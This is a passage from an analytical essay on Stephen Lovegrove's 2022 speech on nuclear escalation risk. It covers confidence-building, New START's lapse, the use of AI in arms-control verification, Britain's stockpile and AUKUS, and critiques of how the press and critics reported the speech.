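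Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement he described extends the principle well beyond nuclear weapons, but his account does not specify how much a person must do, so an officer who approves a machine's plan in seconds could arguably count as involved.

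President Putin joined them on 19 November for the first summit of the three largest nuclear powers. In Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), the three leaders promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They set no timetable and announced no negotiations on limits, and Putin said nobody would be forced to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

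Past experience gives reason for caution about such statements. All five NPT nuclear powers used the same words in January 2022, and Lovegrove quoted them in his speech. Less than two months later, Putin invaded Ukraine and announced a nuclear alert. Daryl Kimball points out in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that the five have had a formal dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on arms control. Kimball campaigns for disarmament and judges progress by a demanding standard. Judged by Lovegrove's more modest aim of avoiding misunderstanding, the military meetings are real progress. But China has been willing to discuss accidents while refusing to discuss the size of its arsenal. At the 2026 NPT conference, its disarmament chief, Sun Xiaobo, said China had no interest in the multilateral nuclear talks that Washington was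 proposing.

### Confidence-building measures

Confidence-building measures are exchanges of information, notifications and visits that help states interpret each other's military activity. Lovegrove wanted to revive them in Europe and extend them to other regions, and he thought progress was possible whatever the wider political climate.

Lovegrove's own example was of a failure. When he and others asked Russian officials about the build-up on Ukraine's border, the officials said it was only an exercise. The Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency, allows a state to demand an explanation of unusual troop movements. Ukraine demanded one in February 2022, but Russia did not provide it.

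The satellite example from the previous section shows that a confidence-building measure does most good when it provides evidence that would be hard to fake, and that a bare reassurance achieves little. After the first strike, A's leaders put the chance of a nuclear attack at about 14 per cent. B then telephones to say that its aims are limited. If B would make such a call 90 per cent of the time when this was true and 80 per cent of the time when it was lying, the call lowers the estimate only to between 12 and 13 per cent. If A instead sees B's mobile missiles still in their garrisons, and would see this 90 per cent of the time if B's aims were limited but only 10 per cent of the time if B were preparing a nuclear attack, the estimate drops to about 2 per cent.

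New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each. It allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year and required regular exchanges of data. Lovegrove cited Britain's support for the treaty's extension in 2021 as proof that formal agreements still had a role. Less than two weeks after he spoke, Russia refused to resume inspections, which had stopped during the pandemic. It suspended its participation in February 2023 but said it would respect the treaty's limits.

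New START expired in February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. Trump had turned down Putin's offer to keep observing the central limits, and his secretary of state, Marco Rubio, wanted a new kind of arms control that included China. By December there were still no negotiations, according to the Arms Control Association. Lovegrove's hope that confidence-building could survive bad politics fits the American and Chinese naval talks but not relations with Russia, where inspections stopped before the treaty's limits ended.

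### AI as a tool for verification

Under this heading, Lovegrove said that Britain's Defence AI Strategy aimed to give AI "a key role" in stopping the spread of weapons and in arms control, where it could help verify and enforce agreements. He also wanted governments to make better use of open-source material, such as commercial satellite images.

Analysts could train a model on images of known missile sites, have it scan a whole country, and then check by eye the places it marks. Other models could compare images over time to detect new construction, or search shipping and company records for front companies buying restricted goods. In an early test published in 2017, researchers at the University of Missouri searched about 90,000 square kilometres of China for surface-to-air missile sites. With a model's help, the search took 42 minutes instead of 60 hours and was about as accurate.

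False alarms are a problem because the things inspectors want to find are rare. Suppose a model examines 100,000 image tiles, 20 of which contain a missile site. If it finds 95 per cent of the sites and wrongly marks 1 per cent of the other tiles, it flags 19 real sites and about 1,000 false ones. Cutting the false alarm rate to one in 10,000 leaves about 10 false alarms, which a small team could check in a day. Better models help a great deal with false alarms, although a state that knows how its rival searches can build decoys.

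Satellite images show silos, but even better image recognition cannot tell whether a silo holds a missile or how many warheads the missile carries. New START inspectors checked the number of warheads by standing beside an opened missile and counting the objects under a cover. A shared verification system would also need software that both sides trusted, and each would fear that the other had hidden a flaw in it. A government accusing another of cheating would need evidence that people could check for themselves, because a model's score would not persuade a sceptical ally. AI is therefore more useful for helping inspectors decide where to look than for replacing them, but there are no American or Russian inspectors now that New START has ended.

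George Perkovich, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, would rather work around emerging technology than make it the focus of arms control. The advantage is that governments would not need to define a cyber weapon or predict the next invention before agreeing, for instance, not to interfere with one another's nuclear command systems. Lovegrove's emphasis on behaviour brings him close to this position, even though his lists of dangers consist mainly of devices.

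### Britain's own weapons and submarines

Jones asked Lovegrove how Britain could press for non-proliferation while planning for more warheads. In 2021 the Johnson government had raised the ceiling on the stockpile from 225 warheads to 260. Earlier governments had planned to reduce the stockpile to 180 by the mid-2020s.

Lovegrove called the increase very marginal. He said that Britain remained committed to disarmament under the NPT, had only one way of delivering its weapons, and had concluded after long study that a minimum credible deterrent required slightly more weapons. The figure of 260 is a ceiling rather than a target, but it is 44 per cent above the level Britain had been heading for. Lovegrove's claim that Britain had the smallest stockpile of the "avowed" nuclear nations is true among the five NPT powers, but not if India and Pakistan, which had roughly 160 warheads each, are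 included. His point about delivery is also out of date, because in 2025 the government decided to buy F-35A aircraft that can carry American nuclear bombs.

The 2021 review also ended the publication of figures for Britain's operational stockpile and deployed warheads. This is more awkward for Lovegrove's case than the British increase, which is tiny beside China's, because it contradicts the measures he was recommending. He told his audience that trust grows "when states are open about their military capabilities and plans".

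He was firmer about AUKUS, under which Australia will acquire nuclear-powered submarines. He said this was not a proliferation issue, because the submarines would not carry nuclear weapons, and that talks with the International Atomic Energy Agency could set a higher standard for handling nuclear material. Critics mainly worry about the fuel. British and American submarines run on weapons-grade uranium, and the agency's standard rules let a state remove material from normal inspection while a submarine uses it. No state has yet done so, and others could follow Australia with fewer precautions. The partners replied in 2023 that Australia would receive sealed reactors that never need refuelling, and would not enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. Those conditions make diversion of fuel to weapons very unlikely in Australia, but they do not bind other countries. In 2025 Trump approved South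 Korean plans for nuclear-powered submarines.

### The 2023 Refresh

Rishi Sunak's government updated the Integrated Review in March 2023, six months after Lovegrove left his post. The Integrated Review Refresh adopted much of his diagnosis. The government warned that the risk of escalation was higher than it had been for decades, and called for new frameworks to manage competition and escalation among several major powers. It kept the integrated approach to deterrence and the higher warhead ceiling.

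Parts of the agenda have also outlasted the Conservative government. At the 2026 NPT conference, Britain joined France and the United States in urging all five nuclear powers to hold strategic stability talks and take practical steps to reduce risk. Flatoff and Kimball note that the three also endorsed confidence-building measures on monitoring nuclear tests, including better detection of very small explosions.

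## How the speech was reported and judged

Much of the press presented the speech as a warning that the West could stumble into nuclear war because it had stopped communicating with Russia and China. A typical headline was Asia Financial's *West Risks Accidental Nuclear War With China, UK Says*. Babel, a Ukrainian news site, attributed the phrase "communication breakdown" to Lovegrove. Other outlets reported that he regretted the loss of "backdoor" channels. Ukrainian News called these "shadow channels" in *A British adviser warns about risks of nuclear war*, an account taken from another Ukrainian outlet.

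According to the transcript, Lovegrove did not say "accidental", "backdoor" or any phrase about a breakdown of communication at CSIS. The reporters may have worked from a written version or a briefing, which could be the origin of "backdoor". Chad Bray, in *UK national security adviser warns of risk of miscalculating into nuclear war*, and Kim Sengupta (2022), in *World entering ‘dangerous new age’ amid rapid spread of lethal weapons*, both quote him on a "dangerous new age of proliferation", but the transcript has "a new and dangerous age". Bray, who wrote for the South China Morning Post, also thought that Lovegrove had spoken by video link, though Lovegrove was there in person.

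### Miscalculation and communication

Some of Lovegrove's actual words took on a different meaning in press reports. He said that wormholes, the sudden jumps described earlier, could cause "rapid escalation to strategic conflict". The Guardian's report linked that phrase to poor communication with Russia and China. In the speech, the phrase follows a list of other causes, from new technology to China's build-up. His complaint that rivals no longer understood one another's doctrine comes afterwards and begins with "Moreover". The Guardian's version is plausible, since misunderstanding could well set off a wormhole, but it makes one cause look like the only one.

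Lovegrove's remark about miscalculation concerned the past. He said Cold War negotiations had given both sides more confidence "that we would not miscalculate our way into nuclear war", and that the West lacked the same foundations with others, particularly China. The Telegraph reported this as a direct warning that such a war could happen, and Bray did much the same. The inference is fair, because if talks once raised confidence, their absence should lower it. CSIS itself had advertised the event by saying that "the potential for misunderstanding and miscalculation grows".

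The word "breakdown" is harder to defend, because it suggests that somebody cut a working channel of communication. Lovegrove did not say that the West had ever had such a channel with China. The channel with Russia worked, but Russia gave a false answer about its troops on Ukraine's border.

Al Jazeera's *Is the world edging towards an ‘accidental’ nuclear war?*, which introduced a televised discussion, reported Lovegrove as saying that communication channels had collapsed and that the invasion of Ukraine was the clearest example. He was actually describing the collapse of confidence-building measures. The distinction matters because a new hotline would help two governments that cannot reach each other, but would do very little if one of them were lying.

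Dave DeCamp's *British Official Says Nuclear War Threat Higher Than During the Cold War* went further than most reports. Lovegrove said that there were now more pathways to escalation, and he recalled that the Cold War had had its own "alarming bumps". He may well have believed that the total risk had risen, but he never compared it across the two periods. More pathways need not mean more danger overall. For example, two routes to war with a 1 per cent chance each in a given year are more dangerous together than six routes with a 0.2 per cent chance each.

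### Technology and the four principles

Sengupta's report for the Independent is the main exception. It opens with the spread of sophisticated weapons to armed groups as well as states, and gives the figures on cruise missiles. It also covers most of the four principles, though not the role Lovegrove wanted for companies and technologists. Its one notable error is to report that Lovegrove called China's nuclear modernisation and combative stance a "daunting prospect", when he applied those words to all four of his categories of weapons together.

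Bray wrote one sentence about technology and mentioned that existing agreements did not cover it. DeCamp did not mention technology, and neither did a commentary in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, *Lovegrove’s nuclear war warning limp, reflects a morbid nostalgia for past power* (2022). Those two pieces and the Washington Examiner's *UK warns about China’s ‘warfighting’ nuclear weapons as Taiwan crisis looms* did not describe the four principles. None of the three mentioned AI, which Lovegrove had said could help inspectors, and neither did Sengupta's piece.

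Dialogue was one of Lovegrove's four principles, and he gave it a single paragraph, but the shorter reports gave the impression that his remedy was more talking. This selective coverage also affected the criticism that followed, much of which responded to a simpler claim about communication than the one he made.

### China's weapons and Taiwan

The Washington Examiner reported that China was developing nuclear weapons for battlefield use and "to coerce others". Lovegrove's sentence was about "existing nuclear states" in general. He then gave China as an example, but said there only that the number and types of its weapons would increase. The only nuclear rhetoric he condemned that morning was Russia's. He had also called Beijing's doctrine opaque, which is hard to reconcile with the Examiner's confident claim about how China means to use its weapons.

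The Examiner connected the speech to a crisis that was just beginning over Taiwan. Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, was considering a visit to the island, and on the day Lovegrove spoke a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman threatened "resolute countermeasures" if she went. The Examiner expressed concern that China might copy Russia by starting a war of aggression and using nuclear threats to keep others out of it. It quoted the Japanese prime minister, Fumio Kishida, who had warned the previous month that Ukraine today might be East Asia tomorrow.

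That is a serious argument, and a larger Chinese arsenal would make such threats more believable. But Lovegrove did not make that argument or mention Taiwan. The events that followed bear more directly on his case for dialogue. Pelosi landed in Taiwan on 2 August, and China held live-fire exercises around the island. On 5 August, when a collision or a stray missile was most likely, China cancelled three sets of military talks with the United States, including the meetings on safety at sea that the two countries have since resumed.

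### The reply in the Global Times

The Global Times belongs to the Chinese Communist Party's main newspaper, so its commentary of 29 July 2022 is a good guide to views the party accepts, but it is not a reply from the Chinese government. The Global Times argued that trust keeps falling even though China, Russia and the West do communicate, so a lack of communication could not be the cause. It blamed the West's "aggressive and overbearing manner", and cited NATO's expansion, American policy on Taiwan, missile defences, abandoned treaties and AUKUS.

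Two commentators were more critical. Song Zhongping, a military analyst, told the paper that Western governments use "proper communication" to mean imposing their will on Beijing and Moscow. Shen Yi, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, blamed unqualified Western officials who accuse China and Russia to avoid problems at home.

Lovegrove could have accepted the paper's premise that talking does not by itself produce trust, since his own example was a Russian assurance he had not believed. He did not call poor communication the root of the danger, so the paper's criticism on this point applies to the headlines about his speech. The paper's complaint about treaties is better founded, because he blamed Russia alone for the end of agreements that the United States had also left.

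The Global Times wrongly stated that the United States has the world's largest nuclear arsenal, when Russia's is larger, and did not answer Lovegrove's concern about China's build-up. The newspaper said it was ridiculous to hype the danger of stumbling into war while Western powers kept provoking China and Russia. The recent talks between Chinese and American officers suggest that Beijing takes this danger more seriously than the commentary did.

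Lovegrove came closest to this criticism when he answered questions. He said there was "more than one narrative out there" about Ukraine, and that the West should not expect agreement just because it had spoken. He also said he would not welcome a world of implacably opposed blocs. But he was thinking about how to win over non-aligned countries, and he did not suggest that Western governments should behave differently towards Russia or China.

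Song closes by remarking that communication between major powers is sometimes "an art of mutual compromise". This is a fair criticism of the four principles, none of which mentions anything that Britain or the United States might give up.

### American policy and the gap in arsenals

DeCamp, the news editor of Antiwar.com, an American site opposed to US military intervention, agreed with Lovegrove that communication was poor. He held Washington responsible for much of this because it had abandoned diplomacy with Moscow after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. He argued that China has little interest in three-way talks while its arsenal is so much smaller than the other two. He put China's arsenal at about 350 warheads, compared with 5,550 for the United States and about 6,200 for Russia. He concluded that an American government serious about including China would first have to agree on large cuts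 with Russia.

DeCamp's American and Russian totals include retired warheads waiting for dismantlement. Without those, the American lead over China in 2022 was nearer 11 to 1 than 16 to 1, and by 2025 it had fallen to about 6 to 1. The gap may still explain why China refuses to discuss numbers, and Lovegrove, who spoke only of China's "disdain" for arms control, should have mentioned it. But China has become no more willing as the gap has quickly narrowed, and nobody knows at what ratio it would negotiate. The objection also applies only to limits on numbers. Two countries can agree rules for incidents at sea however unequal their arsenals are.

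DeCamp added that the United States was raising the risk of nuclear war by paying for Ukraine's defence and supplying intelligence for attacks on Russian forces. Lovegrove's only answer to that kind of charge was that the West had never threatened Russia's sovereignty, and he promised that Britain would "stay the course". He did not discuss whether arms supplies could themselves cause escalation, an obvious question for a speech on this subject. DeCamp's account is just as incomplete, because he treats the aid as the source of the danger and says almost nothing about Russia's decision to invade.

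### The Guardian's editorial

The Guardian (2022) was much friendlier in an editorial the day after the speech. It wrote that Lovegrove might have produced "a welcome piece of strategic thinking at the heart of government", and that the ministers he worked for needed his message most.

Its reasons were mostly about the state of that government. It said Liz Truss was imitating Margaret Thatcher in the hope of succeeding Johnson, and Rishi Sunak was afraid of the Conservative right. That week the House of Commons defence committee had accused the government of being arrogant and unwilling to learn from its mistakes in defence, including over Ukraine. A report from the Institute for Government, a London think tank, had described an understaffed Foreign Office with low morale and shrinking expertise on Russia.

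The detail about expertise strengthens Lovegrove's argument more than the politics does. If Moscow's doctrine is opaque, talks will help only a government whose staff can interpret what they hear, and he said nothing about staff. The editorial also exaggerated his distance from the politicians, since he told Jones that he applauded the statements on defence coming from Britain as it chose a new prime minister.

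Truss won the contest and replaced Lovegrove as adviser within days of taking office. Sunak, whom the editorial had described as too frightened to say anything, later led the government that adopted much of Lovegrove's diagnosis in the 2023 Refresh.

### Specialists

Direct replies from specialists are hard to find. Al Jazeera brought together Sahil Shah, an analyst of nuclear disarmament, Fabrice Pothier, who runs the consultancy Rasmussen Global, and Alexander Titov, a historian at Queen's University Belfast. Its announced question for them was about accidental war and a breakdown in communication, so even this discussion started from the speech as the press had reported it.

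The specialist work closest to the speech came from Lovegrove's hosts, but it was not a response to him. CSIS's *Arms Control after Ukraine*, which Heather Williams and Nicholas Adamopoulos wrote later in 2022, recommends "integrated arms control" without mentioning Lovegrove. It builds on a study with that phrase in its title, which CSIS's Project on Nuclear Issues published in January 2022, six months before he spoke. The study proposed new kinds of agreement covering new weapons and involving new participants, an agenda very similar to Lovegrove's. Because he did not mention the study, people could easily think he had coined the phrase.

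Williams and Adamopoulos raise a harder problem than any of the newspapers did. They write that most arms control tools exist to prevent wars that begin by accident or misperception. Russia's invasion of Ukraine was deliberate, and a lack of crisis channels did not cause it. They argue that Russia and China sometimes want a crisis to look dangerous because the other side's fear is useful to them, and that in those cases neither wants to reduce the risk.

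A government that uses the fear of war as a weapon may see no benefit in reducing that fear. Lovegrove's insistence on deterrence alongside arms control partly addresses this problem, but he also believed that confidence-building could advance "irrespective of wider political contexts", because both sides would plainly benefit.

The two still favour modest steps to reduce risk in the short term. They would negotiate later agreements with Moscow and Beijing separately. Russia's advantage is in short-range nuclear weapons, while the concern with China is the growth of its long-range forces, and a three-way treaty would let either country hold up progress with the other. They also find little in the American arsenal that Washington could offer in return if it has to deter two major rivals at once. That leaves hardly any room for the cuts DeCamp wanted, or for the compromise that Song said such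 talks require.
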